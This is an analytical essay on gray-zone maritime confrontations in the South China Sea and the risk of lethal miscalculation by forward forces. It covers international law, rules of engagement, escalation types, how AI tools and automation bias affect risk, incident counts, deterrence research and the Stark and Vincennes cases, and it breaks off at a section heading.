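# Gray-zone conflict and the risk of lethal miscalculation by forward-deployed forces that use AI

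## Gray-zone conflict, forward forces and the meaning of miscalculation

Gray-zone conflict is coercive state activity meant to change the status quo while staying below the level that would bring a military response. Much of it takes place at sea, between ships of states that are at peace. On 18 September 2026, a China Coast Guard ship and a Philippine fisheries vessel collided near Sabina Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that both countries claim. The Philippine crew was taking fuel to Filipino fishermen about 54 nautical miles off Palawan. AsiaOne's *China vessel rams and damages Philippine boat on refuelling mission* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The Philippine Coast Guard called the collision a deliberate ramming, while the China Coast Guard said the Philippine vessel had ignored repeated warnings, changed course and accelerated across the Chinese ship's bow. The impact bent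 railings and scattered debris over the deck but hurt nobody. In the Philippine video, crew members shout to brace for impact. *Exclusive footage shows Philippine vessel repeatedly cutting across CCG vessel's bow* (Feng and Fan, 2026) describes Chinese clips of the Philippine vessel crossing ahead twice in ten minutes.

A lethal miscalculation is a use of force that kills and that rests on a false belief about what a contact is, what it intends or how its government will respond. A contact is any ship, aircraft or object that sensors have detected and the crew must identify. The people most exposed to such mistakes serve in forward-deployed forces, which are military units that live or patrol far from home and close to a rival's forces or claims. Many of their voyages are presence operations, in which they sail in plain view to deter a rival, reassure an ally or contest a claim. The rival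 then sends forces to watch them. Zhang (2026), in *PLA vessels shadow US-Philippine drills in South China Sea near disputed shoal*, reported one such encounter near Scarborough Shoal in June, after which Beijing complained that the joint patrols undermined regional stability.

### Ambiguity, gradual steps and deniability

Two definitions of the gray zone from 2015 shaped most later discussion. One comes from a white paper that US Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, issued in September of that year. *Defining the Gray Zone Challenge* (Maxwell, 2015) reprints this definition, which covers contests between or within states or other groups that are neither war nor peace in the traditional sense. In these contests, the nature of the conflict is ambiguous, it is unclear who the parties are, or it is uncertain which policies and laws apply.

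The political scientist Michael Mazarr defined gray-zone conflict more narrowly in *Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015), a monograph for the US Army War College. He described it as a cohesive campaign for political ends that relies mostly on nonmilitary tools, moves gradually, and stays below the thresholds that would set off open conventional war. Because the campaign is gradual, the defender must either let each step pass or escalate over something that looks trivial. In an analysis Mazarr quotes, the question is how a policymaker in Washington could justify drawing a red line in front of one oil rig, or one Chinese platoon on a pile of rocks. No single step is worth a war with a major power, yet enough of them together could change who controls a region.

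Deniability is easiest to see in the maritime militia, which consists of nominally civilian vessels, often fishing boats, that act under state direction. Ang (2019), in *Deterring Maritime Gray Zone Aggression Ethically with Emerging Technologies*, points out that a government can benefit from the militia's aggression while disclaiming responsibility for it. Militia boats and coastguard ships also reduce the advantage of a stronger navy, because its officers worry about the legal and practical consequences of using warships against them. An official US report quoted by OODA Loop makes deniability part of its definition of gray-zone conflict by excluding any direct use of acknowledged regular forces.

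That exclusion fits some cases badly. At Sabina Shoal, both vessels openly belonged to their governments, which issued statements within hours and did not disown their crews. Each government denied fault, and film did not settle the matter. For the study of miscalculation, the ability to deny fault matters at least as much as hidden identity, because after a death two governments could agree on who was there and still disagree completely about what had happened.

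Critics have long complained that the term is too loose. Hal Brands, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), warned that a label for everything short of conventional war between states risks becoming "amorphous and analytically useless", and recommended Mazarr's narrower version. Elkus (2015), in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here*, did not think that version solved the problem, and pointed to precedents. Germany in the 1930s used propaganda, subversion and military manoeuvres to gain territory without provoking Britain and France. The strategist Thomas Schelling had described how to press an opponent while staying under the threshold for retaliation. Gunboat diplomacy is older still, and powers satisfied with the status quo have used these methods as freely as dissatisfied ones. Elkus also feared that strategists would study the label and neglect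 the goals behind the behaviour.

Mazarr (2015), in *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order*, had already granted much of this a week earlier, in reply to a previous attack by the same critic. He accepted that the concept was muddled and its contents were old, "but only to a degree". He argued that recent campaigns were distinct in their coherence, intention and urgency. Nuclear weapons and economic interdependence had made major war unusually unattractive, and states had new tools, from cyberattacks to artificial islands. He also excluded terrorism, insurgency and hybrid campaigns that include classic military operations. But his definition differed between the monograph, where a gray-zone campaign does not seek conclusive results within a specific period, and the reply, where it pursues its goals "within a certain period of time". Later papers continued the dispute. Echevarria (2016),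 in *Operating in the Gray Zone*, saw only classic coercion under a new name, and Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, called gray-zone conflict and hybrid war "two failures" in their subtitle.

The critics are probably right that gray-zone strategy is not new, but its age makes no difference to the risk a crew runs when it meets a hostile coastguard at close quarters. Elkus, one of these critics, argued that Russian and Chinese leaders do not recognise the line between war and peace that Western writers take for granted. If so, the two sides in an encounter may disagree about where the threshold of war lies, and a government that means to stay below it can cross it without knowing.

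### The "armed attack" threshold

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Coercion that involves some force but does not amount to an armed attack breaks the Charter's prohibition without triggering that right. Mazarr lists staying below the threshold of armed attack among the aims of gray-zone strategy, since it denies the defender a lawful reason to retaliate.

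The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, gave its main ruling on the gap between a use of force and an armed attack in 1986. The United States had armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua and attacked Nicaraguan ports, and it argued that it was helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica defend themselves against Nicaragua. The court rejected that argument. It separated "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms, which may be unlawful but do not give rise to a right of self-defence. The distinction depends on scale and effects. When a state sends an armed band across a border, that is an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been one, "rather than a mere frontier incident". Supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. The court found that American manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders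 did not, in the circumstances, even amount to an unlawful threat of force.

The judgment also matters to alliances, because an ally may use force in collective self-defence only if the victim has declared itself under attack and asked for help. Under that rule, the United States could not decide on the Philippines' behalf that a collision was an armed attack.

The International Court of Justice (2003) applied the test at sea in the *Oil Platforms* case. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the US flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence. The court held that the United States had to prove that Iran fired the missile, and that it had not done so. The satellite images were not clear enough, and nobody had recovered fragments of the missile. A Kuwaiti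 officer had testified to the missile's path, but ten years after the event and without having seen the launch or the impact.

The judges then assumed, for argument's sake, that Iran was responsible for every incident the United States complained of: the missile, several minings and shots at helicopters. They still did not think the incidents, "even taken cumulatively", were an armed attack on the United States. The missile was fired from more than 100 km away, so it could not have been aimed at that particular ship, and no evidence showed that Iran had laid the mines specifically for American vessels.

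This law is discouraging for a government facing a campaign of many small steps, because it must prove each incident separately, and even taken together they may not justify self-defence. The judges left open whether the mining of a single warship might be enough. The United States has never accepted this threshold, and in its view any unlawful use of force can give rise to a right of self-defence. Two rivals can therefore disagree about whether the law permits a shot in reply to the same incident.

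### Rules of engagement, hostile act and hostile intent

An officer on the bridge works from rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom a unit may use force, rather than from Article 51. Each state writes its own rules and keeps parts of them secret, because a rival who knew exactly what would draw fire could stop just short of it.

The published part of the American standing rules permits a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the unit, or against people and property it has orders to protect, and includes force that directly impedes the unit's mission. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force, which in practice means the unit judges that a contact is about to attack. Hostile intent permits the unit to fire first, but any response must be necessary and proportionate. "Imminent"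 need not mean immediate, so the commander has a good deal of discretion.

Gray-zone tactics test both triggers. gCaptain's *Chinese Coast Guard Struck Navy Sailor in South China Sea Encounter* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Philippine military accused Chinese coastguard personnel of hitting a sailor on the head with a wooden baton. Global Times' *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (2026) reported that the China Coast Guard said on 5 December that it had used water cannon on a Philippine coastguard ship near a Chinese research vessel. Read literally, the American definition of a hostile act would cover much of this conduct. But gunfire would be hard to call a proportionate response, and crews mostly respond with their ships' hulls, water hoses and cameras.

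Hostile intent is the more dangerous of the two because it is a prediction. A crew must infer what strangers are about to do from their course, speed, radar emissions and silence on the radio. The crew may kill harmless people if it fires too soon, or lose its own if it waits too long. International law gives little help here. In 1986 the International Court of Justice expressed no view on whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent attack, because neither party had raised the issue.

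### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Mazarr thought war between major powers remained plausible, but expected it to come through "accident, miscalculation, and misperception" more than through a leader's conscious choice. That phrase groups together several routes to a wider conflict.

Deliberate escalation is the simplest kind. In April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the explosion injured ten sailors. Four days later US forces attacked two Iranian oil complexes, after warning the people on them, and put two Iranian frigates out of action. The United States chose to widen the fight and explained its reasons in a letter to the UN Security Council.

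Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other to see it as crossing a line. In October 1950, for example, American-led troops crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. Washington discounted Beijing's warnings, and China entered the war.

Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in authority intended. One night in August 1940, German bombers, apparently off course, bombed central London against Hitler's orders. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks the German air force had shifted its main effort to London.

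Lethal miscalculation can fall under more than one of these types. If a crew mistakes an airliner for a fighter and shoots it down, the false belief is about the aircraft, and any escalation that follows is accidental for the crew's government. If a captain rams a boat expecting a diplomatic protest and gets a gun battle, the false belief is about the other government, and the escalation is inadvertent. A gun that fires because of an electrical fault can also start a war, but the first shot involves no miscalculation because no one believed anything false.

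One chain of events may contain more than one type of miscalculation. A government that takes a mistake for policy may retaliate deliberately. The events of 1988 come close to this. Washington was certain that Iran had laid the mine, and it acted within four days. Fifteen years later, the International Court of Justice found the evidence for this inconclusive and held that the mining was not an armed attack by Iran.

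### Four kinds of military AI

"Does AI make this worse?" is too coarse a question. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, go through the systems that armed forces use or may soon use, and show that a criticism of one often fails to carry over to another. For forward forces, four kinds matter most:

- Contact classification software sorts radar tracks, camera images and ships' identification signals, and gives the crew a probable label for each contact.
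- Large language models, AI systems trained on text, summarise intelligence reports, answer questions and draft plans.
- Automated defences track incoming missiles, aircraft or drones and, in their most automatic settings, fire without a separate human order for each shot.
- Uncrewed vehicles patrol, watch or carry weapons on, above or below the sea with nobody aboard, under remote control or autonomously.

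Classification software and language models are usually decision-support systems, which sort, summarise or recommend while a person keeps the formal decision. Militaries have used decision support since the 1970s. Early versions ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, whereas recent ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, as Wood and colleagues explain. Some products combine several kinds of AI. Palantir's MetaConstellation platform, for example, combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-identification data, detects objects in the images, and lets users ask questions in plain English. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the marketing.

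An automated defence or an uncrewed vehicle can be an autonomous system, a machine that chooses some of its actions from what it senses, without a person directing each one. Not all of these systems count as AI under every definition. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a system to learn from data, which excludes the many shipboard guns that follow fixed rules. Such systems still belong in the discussion because a crew supervising a fast automatic weapon has the same few seconds to stop it whether or not its software learned from data.

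Different kinds of AI have different weaknesses. A language model can hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement as fact. A radar classifier can mislabel a real object, but it does not invent written evidence as a language model can. Users of either can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

### Encounters, mistakes and wider fighting

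The chance of a wider conflict in a given year depends on the number of encounters that year (N), the chance that any one of them turns lethal by mistake (p), and the chance that the deaths lead to wider fighting (q). When the risk is small, it is approximately N × p × q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals' forces meet 1,000 times a year, that one meeting in 10,000 ends in a mistaken killing, and that one such killing in 20 sets off wider fighting. The chance of wider fighting is then 1 in 200 a year, and nearly 1 in 10 over twenty years. Because the factors multiply, a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. If a navy halves the chance of a mistaken killing per meeting with better identification software, but then sends out twice as many patrols because it trusts the software, the overall risk is the same as before.

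AI can push each factor in either direction. Cheap uncrewed patrols may multiply encounters, while long-range sensing may let commanders avoid some by watching from farther away. Classification software may identify an airliner that a tired crew would have mistaken for a fighter, but a wrong label may also lead a crew to fire when it had been right to hesitate. After a death, quick analysis of sensor records could persuade a government that the other side had made a mistake, or a confidently worded error from a language model could lead it to believe the killing was deliberate.

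The formula does not account for differences between encounters, and a few tense ones probably carry most of the risk. Its factors are also not independent. A killing that does not start a war still changes later encounters, because crews arrive frightened and their governments rewrite their orders.

The right comparison for any of these systems is human error at the same task. A classifier that errs once in 10,000 encounters is an improvement only if the crew would have erred more often without it. Measuring the difference is hard because mistaken killings are rare. If 1,000 encounters pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is thirty times the classifier's error rate in this example, so a year without a mistaken killing is weak evidence that a new system is safer than the crew working alone.

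## How patrols and pressure at sea create dangerous encounters

Rival ships and aircraft usually come within metres of each other because one side has decided to go where the other objects to its presence, and the other has decided to get in the way. Governments continue to make these decisions knowing that the encounters can kill people. In October 2026, for instance, China's military sent forces to watch an American warship that it accused of "illegally" entering the waters around a disputed shoal. Reuters' *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026) also described a standoff further north between Taiwan and a Chinese vessel.

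### Why states accept the danger

Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to start a major war over a reef is hard to believe, because the war would also ruin the state that started it. But a state can believably threaten to do something that might start one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He pictured two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, but will be more impressed if he rocks the boat so that it may tip over.

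A government can gain on average by risking a war it would never choose. Suppose the war would do it 99 times as much harm as winning a shoal would do it good, and that standing firm carries a chance *r* of war and otherwise wins the shoal. On average, the government gains if 1 − *r* is greater than 99*r*, which means *r* must be below 1 in 100. A rival that values the shoal less, or fears the war more, has a lower limit on the risk it can accept. If both keep raising the risk, the one that reaches its limit first should back down, which is why Schelling described crises as competitions in risk-taking.

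In practice neither side knows the other's limit, each has a reason to exaggerate its own, and no captain can measure *r* while two ships are closing on each other. A government may think it is running a risk of 1 in 1,000 when the risk is really 1 in 50. The theory also implies that a state relying on risk has a reason to resist making encounters completely safe, because a manoeuvre that carried no danger would put no pressure on anyone.

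Schelling also wrote about the small steps that Mazarr later put at the centre of gray-zone strategy. In his example, a child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades deeper, and no single step seems worth punishing. At sea, a small step can also leave the dangerous decision to the other side. A coastguard ship that stops across a channel has used no force, but the approaching captain must halt, turn or hit it. Whoever had the last chance to avoid a collision tends to look responsible for it, which helps explain why both accounts of the Sabina Shoal collision focused on which ship had steered into the other.

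Some of the danger may come more from habit than from strategy. Hu Bo directs the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Beijing institute that tracks American forces. In Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026), he described American front-line units as being on "autopilot", making closer and more dangerous approaches although Washington's attention had moved elsewhere. Hu has an interest in blaming the Americans, but his point could apply to any navy, because a scheduled patrol goes ahead unless someone decides to cancel it.

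### When deterrence looks like preparation for attack

States run presence operations to convince rivals that aggression would fail. But the rival sees warships and reconnaissance aircraft near its coast, which would look much the same before an attack. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe, and the second state's response then seems to confirm the first one's fears. Watts, Rooney and colleagues (2022), who studied American forces and Russian reactions for the research organisation RAND, warned that a rival may mistake a large exercise for the prelude to an attack. They also found that Russia often reacted after a considerable delay, which makes it harder for either side to tell which action provoked which response.

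Each side's analysts describe the other side's intelligence-gathering in nearly the same words. *US military presence near China documented* (Zhao, 2025) quotes a Chinese report that listed "battlefield preparations" among American activities in the South China Sea. *China's Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance* (Macias, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls Chinese seabed surveys "intelligence preparation of the operational environment". Both descriptions are plausible, because data on water temperature, salinity and currents help a navy's sonar find submarines. That is useful both to a state that fears an attack and to one that plans to launch one.

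The right remedy depends on what the rival wants. If both states mainly want security, reassurance and distance will ease tensions. If one is taking territory in small steps, the same restraint encourages it to take more. Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea of the security dilemma in the 1970s, stressed that a policy suited to one situation can be disastrous in the other. China and the United States each describe themselves as the defender, and a crew at sea has no way to determine who is right.

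### From blocking to radar lock-on

Ships usually exert pressure at sea through manoeuvres and water cannon rather than gunfire. They block, shadow, crowd and sometimes ram one another. Even water cannon can injure people. In March 2024, Chinese water cannon shattered the windscreen of a Philippine supply boat and injured four people.

Some of the closest fighting has taken place at Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippine navy deliberately ran an old ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground in 1999 and has kept a small garrison aboard ever since. On 17 June 2024, Chinese coastguard crews in small boats, some of them carrying knives and axes, stopped Philippine navy boats bringing supplies, punctured their hulls and took rifles. A Filipino sailor lost a finger, according to gCaptain. A senior official in Manila first suggested that the clash was a misunderstanding or an accident. The defence secretary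 then rejected that view, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called the action deliberate, though not an armed attack. The Philippine government had its own film and witnesses, but it still took days to decide what it thought had happened.

Two people died when two Chinese ships collided near Scarborough Shoal on 11 August 2025. The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision* reconstructs the collision. A Chinese coastguard cutter, CCG 3104, was chasing the Philippine coastguard ship *Suluan* from astern with its water cannon out. A Chinese navy destroyer, the *Guilin*, crossed at high speed from the *Suluan*'s starboard side to cut it off. The *Suluan* accelerated out of the way, which left the destroyer's hull in front of the cutter. The impact crushed about 30 feet of the cutter's bow.

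Beijing confirmed the confrontation that day but did not mention a collision or any casualties. AFP's *China confirms sailors died in 2025 South China Sea collision* (2026) reports that the deaths became public almost a year later, when the force that runs the China Coast Guard honoured four "martyrs". Two of them, aged 21 and 25, had died on the date of the collision in what official profiles called a "rights defense operation". For almost a year, a count of announced deaths would have included none from this encounter.

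In the air, the most alarming signal is a radar lock-on. A search radar sweeps the sky to find aircraft, while a fire-control radar tracks one aircraft so that a missile can hit it. The target's warning receiver picks up the beam, but the pilot cannot tell whether a missile will follow. On 6 December 2025, Japan reported that J-15 fighters from the Chinese carrier *Liaoning* had twice directed their radar at Japanese F-15s over the high seas southeast of Okinawa, the second time on and off for about half an hour. China answered that the Japanese aircraft had disturbed a training exercise and that fighters routinely use search radar in training. Modern radars can search and track at once, so the signal alone may not show which side is right. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, never agreed about a similar accusation Japan made against a South Korean destroyer in 2018.

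The most serious reported clash of 2026 between Chinese and Philippine crews was the July baton incident at Second Thomas Shoal. By the Philippine military's account, as gCaptain reported it, eight Chinese coastguard personnel in an inflatable boat approached the *Sierra Madre* to take photographs and video, and the blow came when two Philippine navy boats moved to drive them off. AFP's *China Claims 'Reciprocal' Retaliation in Sea Clash With Philippines* (2026) quotes the China Coast Guard calling this account a "complete reversal of the truth" and referring to "reciprocal countermeasures", meaning that the Filipinos had started it. Each government summoned the other's ambassador. China's foreign minister was due in Manila for talks at the time. Four days after the clash, Chinese ships fired water cannon at two Philippine fisheries vessels, according to ABC News' *China forces fire water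 cannon at Philippine ships in South China Sea* (2026).

After the clash of June 2024, the two governments had reached a provisional understanding that let supplies through to the *Sierra Madre*. The July fight began over photography, which the understanding did not cover. Pressure can shift in this way from methods that an understanding covers to methods that it does not.

Other methods rely on numbers or ambiguity. Militia boats anchor in swarms around a reef, and a coastguard captain has to deal with many crews who may be fishermen, state agents or both. Survey ships raise a different problem because their work appears scientific. Macias and colleagues used ships' identification broadcasts to track more than 200 research vessels from 48 countries between January 2020 and December 2025. Chinese vessels spent a significantly larger share of their time on the high seas near undersea cables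 and other infrastructure, with a sharp increase in 2024. Some sailed in the parallel lines that surveyors use to map the seabed. This shows interest in where cables lie, but it does not establish a plan to cut them.

Such ships can bring armed escorts. The water-cannon incident of 5 December 2026 began when a large Philippine coastguard ship went to stop and document the work of a Chinese research vessel, the *Tan Suo Er Hao*, more than 100 nautical miles off Ilocos Norte in the northern Philippines. ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026) noted that the incident was closer to the main Philippine islands than most earlier confrontations, which had taken place around shoals and reefs. The United States condemned the Chinese action and has repeatedly warned that its treaty with the Philippines covers armed attacks on Philippine forces, ships and aircraft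 in the South China Sea.

### Who counts the encounters

Most published counts come from organisations with a stake in the result, and they tend to cover the other side's activity. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026) reported about 1,200 American reconnaissance flights over the sea in 2025, compared with Zhao's figure of about 1,000 for 2024. It also reported that American surveillance and survey ships spent 197 ship-days there and that carrier groups entered nine times. The report calls intensive military activity near another state's coast contrary to the spirit of the UN Charter, a position that China holds and the United States does not share. For the wider Western Pacific, China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), cited SCSPI's figures of about 200 warships from 18 countries outside the region and more than 20,000 aircraft sorties.

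By SCSPI's count, some American military activity near China has declined. It recorded three transits of the Taiwan Strait by American warships in 2025, down from 12 in 2021, and only two publicised voyages close to islands that China claims. It attributed the growth in reconnaissance mainly to drones and to bases in the Philippines. If its figures are right, the United States now conducts fewer operations meant to be seen by China and collects more information.

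The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), at a Washington think tank, counts Chinese militia boats using commercial satellite images because most of them do not show up reliably on the ship-identification system. The Manila Times' *China's maritime militia presence in South China Sea hit record high* (2026) reported that AMTI counted an average of 241 militia vessels a day in 2025 at the reefs it monitors, up from 232 the year before. Chen's *China's presence at Scarborough Shoal in South China Sea 'unprecedented' in 2025* reported AMTI's finding that Chinese patrols had kept up a nearly year-round presence at the shoal. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a research site from Vietnam, which has its own claims in the South China Sea, counted at least 142 Chinese military exercises there in 2025, up from 119 in 2024 and 86 in 2023. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific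 in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) also found a rise in Chinese activity around Taiwan and Japan.

These figures count ships, flights and exercises, many of which involve no contact between rivals. The best recent figures on incidents come from *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up*, by Su Mon and Buenaventura (2026) of ACLED, a nonprofit that records political violence around the world. They found three collisions, 16 confrontations (water cannon, tear gas, boardings and seizures) and 56 cases of harassment (including blocking, lasers, near collisions and the use of fire-control radar) between 1 January 2025 and 27 May 2026, or about one incident a week. The true number is probably higher, and the reported incidents disproportionately involve the Philippines, which regularly takes journalists to the disputed shoals.

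### How small risks add up

If a single flight has a probability *p* of ending in a fatal collision or shooting, it passes safely with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent flights all pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one fatal accident is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 1,200, the result is about 11 per cent a year. The value of *p* is purely illustrative, because nobody knows the real one, and the result depends heavily on it:

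| Chance of a fatal accident per flight | Over 1,200 flights (one year) | Over 12,000 flights (ten years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 70% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2% | 11% |

If each of these missions carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, an officer flying one would be right to think it safe, but a minister who approved the whole year's programme would be accepting a risk of about one in nine.

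Roughly 2,200 flights in 2024 and 2025 produced no reported fatal collision, but this does little to narrow the range. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the probability of no fatal collision in that many flights would be 11 per cent. At 1 in 10,000 it would be 80 per cent, and at 1 in 100,000 about 98 per cent. The highest value of *p* therefore looks unlikely, but two years of flights are too few to tell which of the other two is closer to the truth.

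The independence assumption is also doubtful, because both sides change how they fly after an accident. Some flights are also more dangerous than others, since a fighter pilot who likes to show off adds far more risk than a cautious one. Some of the 1,200 aircraft were drones. A collision with a drone would not kill an American crew, though it could still kill the pilot who hit it.

Governments can also change *p* by policy. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 coercive or risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a marked drop after the two countries' presidents met that November. If those reports are right, much of the danger came from the behavior China ordered or tolerated from its pilots, and reducing it required no new technology.

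### Does presence deter?

Patrols could be worth an occasional accident if they prevented wars. In *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, Frederick, Watts and colleagues at RAND (2020) tested whether American forces abroad deter conflict. They used decades of data to compare the kinds of American forces stationed in or near a country with the later number of militarised disputes, which range from shows of force to war. Because the United States may send troops where it already expects trouble, they first modelled where it sends them. They then studied crises from 1946 to 2015 and looked closely at two, Berlin in 1961 and Iraq in 1994.

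The study found that heavy ground forces near a threatened ally were associated with fewer disputes, but it found "little, if any" evidence of deterrence by air and naval forces. In general, the easier a force was to move, the weaker the evidence that it deterred anyone. One possible reason is that a ship signals less commitment because it can leave quickly. Another is that the effects of mobile forces are harder to measure, so the result does not show that navies fail to deter. The US Army funded the study as part of a project on the role of ground forces, and the main finding favors the Army's interests.

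Light ground forces inside an ally's borders were associated with more disputes, but not more wars. Frederick and colleagues suggest that probing, signalling and friction at close quarters may explain this, but the result depends heavily on the case of Japan.

Once a crisis had begun, however, sending forces was associated with less escalation. About two-thirds of all crises escalated to major clashes or war, compared with only a little more than a quarter of those in which the United States rushed forces to the region. None of the crises with ground deployments escalated, and only one with air deployments did. Naval deployments were associated with a smaller but still sizeable reduction. These figures come from only about two dozen cases. The countries that received help were also no more likely to get what they wanted.

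Later studies are less favorable to routine patrols. Martini, Radin and colleagues (2023), in *Deterring Russia and Iran*, found no statistically significant deterrent effect from short naval presence missions or bomber flights, and some sign that they might encourage a rival to test limits. Watts and colleagues analysed data from about 1946 to 2010 and found that the continuous presence of forces in a region was associated with fewer hostile measures below the level of war, while exercises and other military activities were associated with slightly more. The effect of exercises seemed weaker when the United States held them farther from Russia and made them more predictable.

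The Stimson Center's *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases* found that permanent troops have little effect on deterrence, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's conclusion about them. It found that moving an aircraft carrier group or an amphibious group did deter rivals. The two bodies of research partly agree about crises, since both find that sending forces at a moment of danger can help. Redirecting a carrier in response to a threat sends the rival a signal that a scheduled patrol does not.

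None of this research measures the risk of accidents, and most of it concerns Europe, the Middle East or a period before China built its artificial islands. Still, it gives little support to the idea that more frequent patrols strengthen deterrence. Some patrols have other purposes, such as contesting a legal claim or reassuring an ally, and governments have to decide how much risk those purposes justify.

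### Do accidents start wars?

Some scholars think the danger of accidental war is largely a myth. In a 1995 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars since 1816 that began because one state struck first in the belief that the other was about to attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that it is hard to find any war that truly began by accident, and that even in 1914 the leaders understood the risks they were taking. On this view, governments still have to decide to fight after an incident, and danger usually makes them more careful.

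The best modern case for the sceptics is the collision of 1 April 2001. Two Chinese fighters intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft with 24 people aboard about 70 miles southeast of the Chinese island of Hainan. One of the fighter pilots, Wang Wei, came very close more than once before hitting one of the EP-3's propellers. His fighter broke up and he died. The EP-3 rolled and fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control and landed on Hainan. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the unauthorised landing. American surveillance flights resumed in May.

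The US National Security Agency counts more than 40 American reconnaissance aircraft shot down during the Cold War, between 1945 and 1977. Many of their crews died, but none of these losses started a war between the United States and the Soviet Union or China.

This is strong evidence that most deaths of this kind do not lead to war, but it is not enough to show that the risk is negligible. Even if all 40 cases were comparable, the absence of war in any of them would be consistent with a chance of escalation of up to about 7 per cent per incident, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Multiplied by the illustrative 11 per cent annual chance of a fatal accident, that gives a risk of wider fighting of up to 0.8 per cent a year. A sceptic can reasonably say the true figure is far lower, but the historical record is too short to prove it, and two of Reiter's three exceptions were among the deadliest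 wars of the twentieth century.

The two camps are also partly answering different questions. Wars that nobody chose may be almost unknown, but governments have chosen war after an incident. Su Mon and Buenaventura point to the Philippine-American War of 1899, which began when an American soldier shot a Filipino who was advancing towards a bridge. A sceptic could fairly answer that two armies were already facing each other over who would rule the country, and that the shot only determined when the war began. But rivals in the gray zone also face each other over something both want, and an incident may start a war that diplomacy would have averted given more time.

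Near misses are the other reason for doubt. If the EP-3's pilot had not recovered from the dive, the 24 Americans aboard would have died and could not have given their account. In the 2025 collision off Scarborough Shoal, both vessels were Chinese, so China had nobody to retaliate against and could keep silent about its dead for a year. If the *Suluan*, a much smaller Philippine ship, had been slower, the destroyer might have hit it instead, in front of Philippine cameras. Marcos had said in May 2024 that the killing of a Filipino by a wilful act would come very close to an act of war, and Manila would have had to decide within hours whether the collision fit that description.

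## How a crew decides that a contact is hostile

A ship's crew has minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, while a government may have hours to decide what a collision meant. The crew works in the combat information centre, a darkened room of radar consoles and screens.

### From detection to firing

The crew works through five overlapping steps. Radar operators first form a track, a running record of the contact's position, course, speed and height. They then try to identify the contact. Under a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), the ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The crew also checks airline timetables, air corridors and any radar signals the contact gives off. Next, the crew warns the contact by radio and, while waiting for an answer, judges its intent from how it is moving. Finally, the captain, or an officer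 acting for the captain, decides whether to fire.

The time available depends on distance. An aircraft flying at 380 knots covers more than six nautical miles a minute. If radar picks it up at 47 nautical miles and the captain wants to fire before it comes within 10, the crew has less than six minutes to complete all five steps.

Two American crews went through these steps in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months of each other and made opposite mistakes. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry into the first, whose findings the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the second, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Their timelines give these approximate figures, in minutes after radar contact:

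| Step | USS *Stark*, 17 May 1987 | USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Already reported as an Iraqi fighter | 3 (wrongly, as an Iranian F-14) |
| First radio warning | 7 | 2 |
| Officers treat it as a threat | 6 | 4 |
| Decision to fire | Never | 7 |
| Missile hits | 8 (the ship) | 7 (the airliner) |

### The Stark holds its fire

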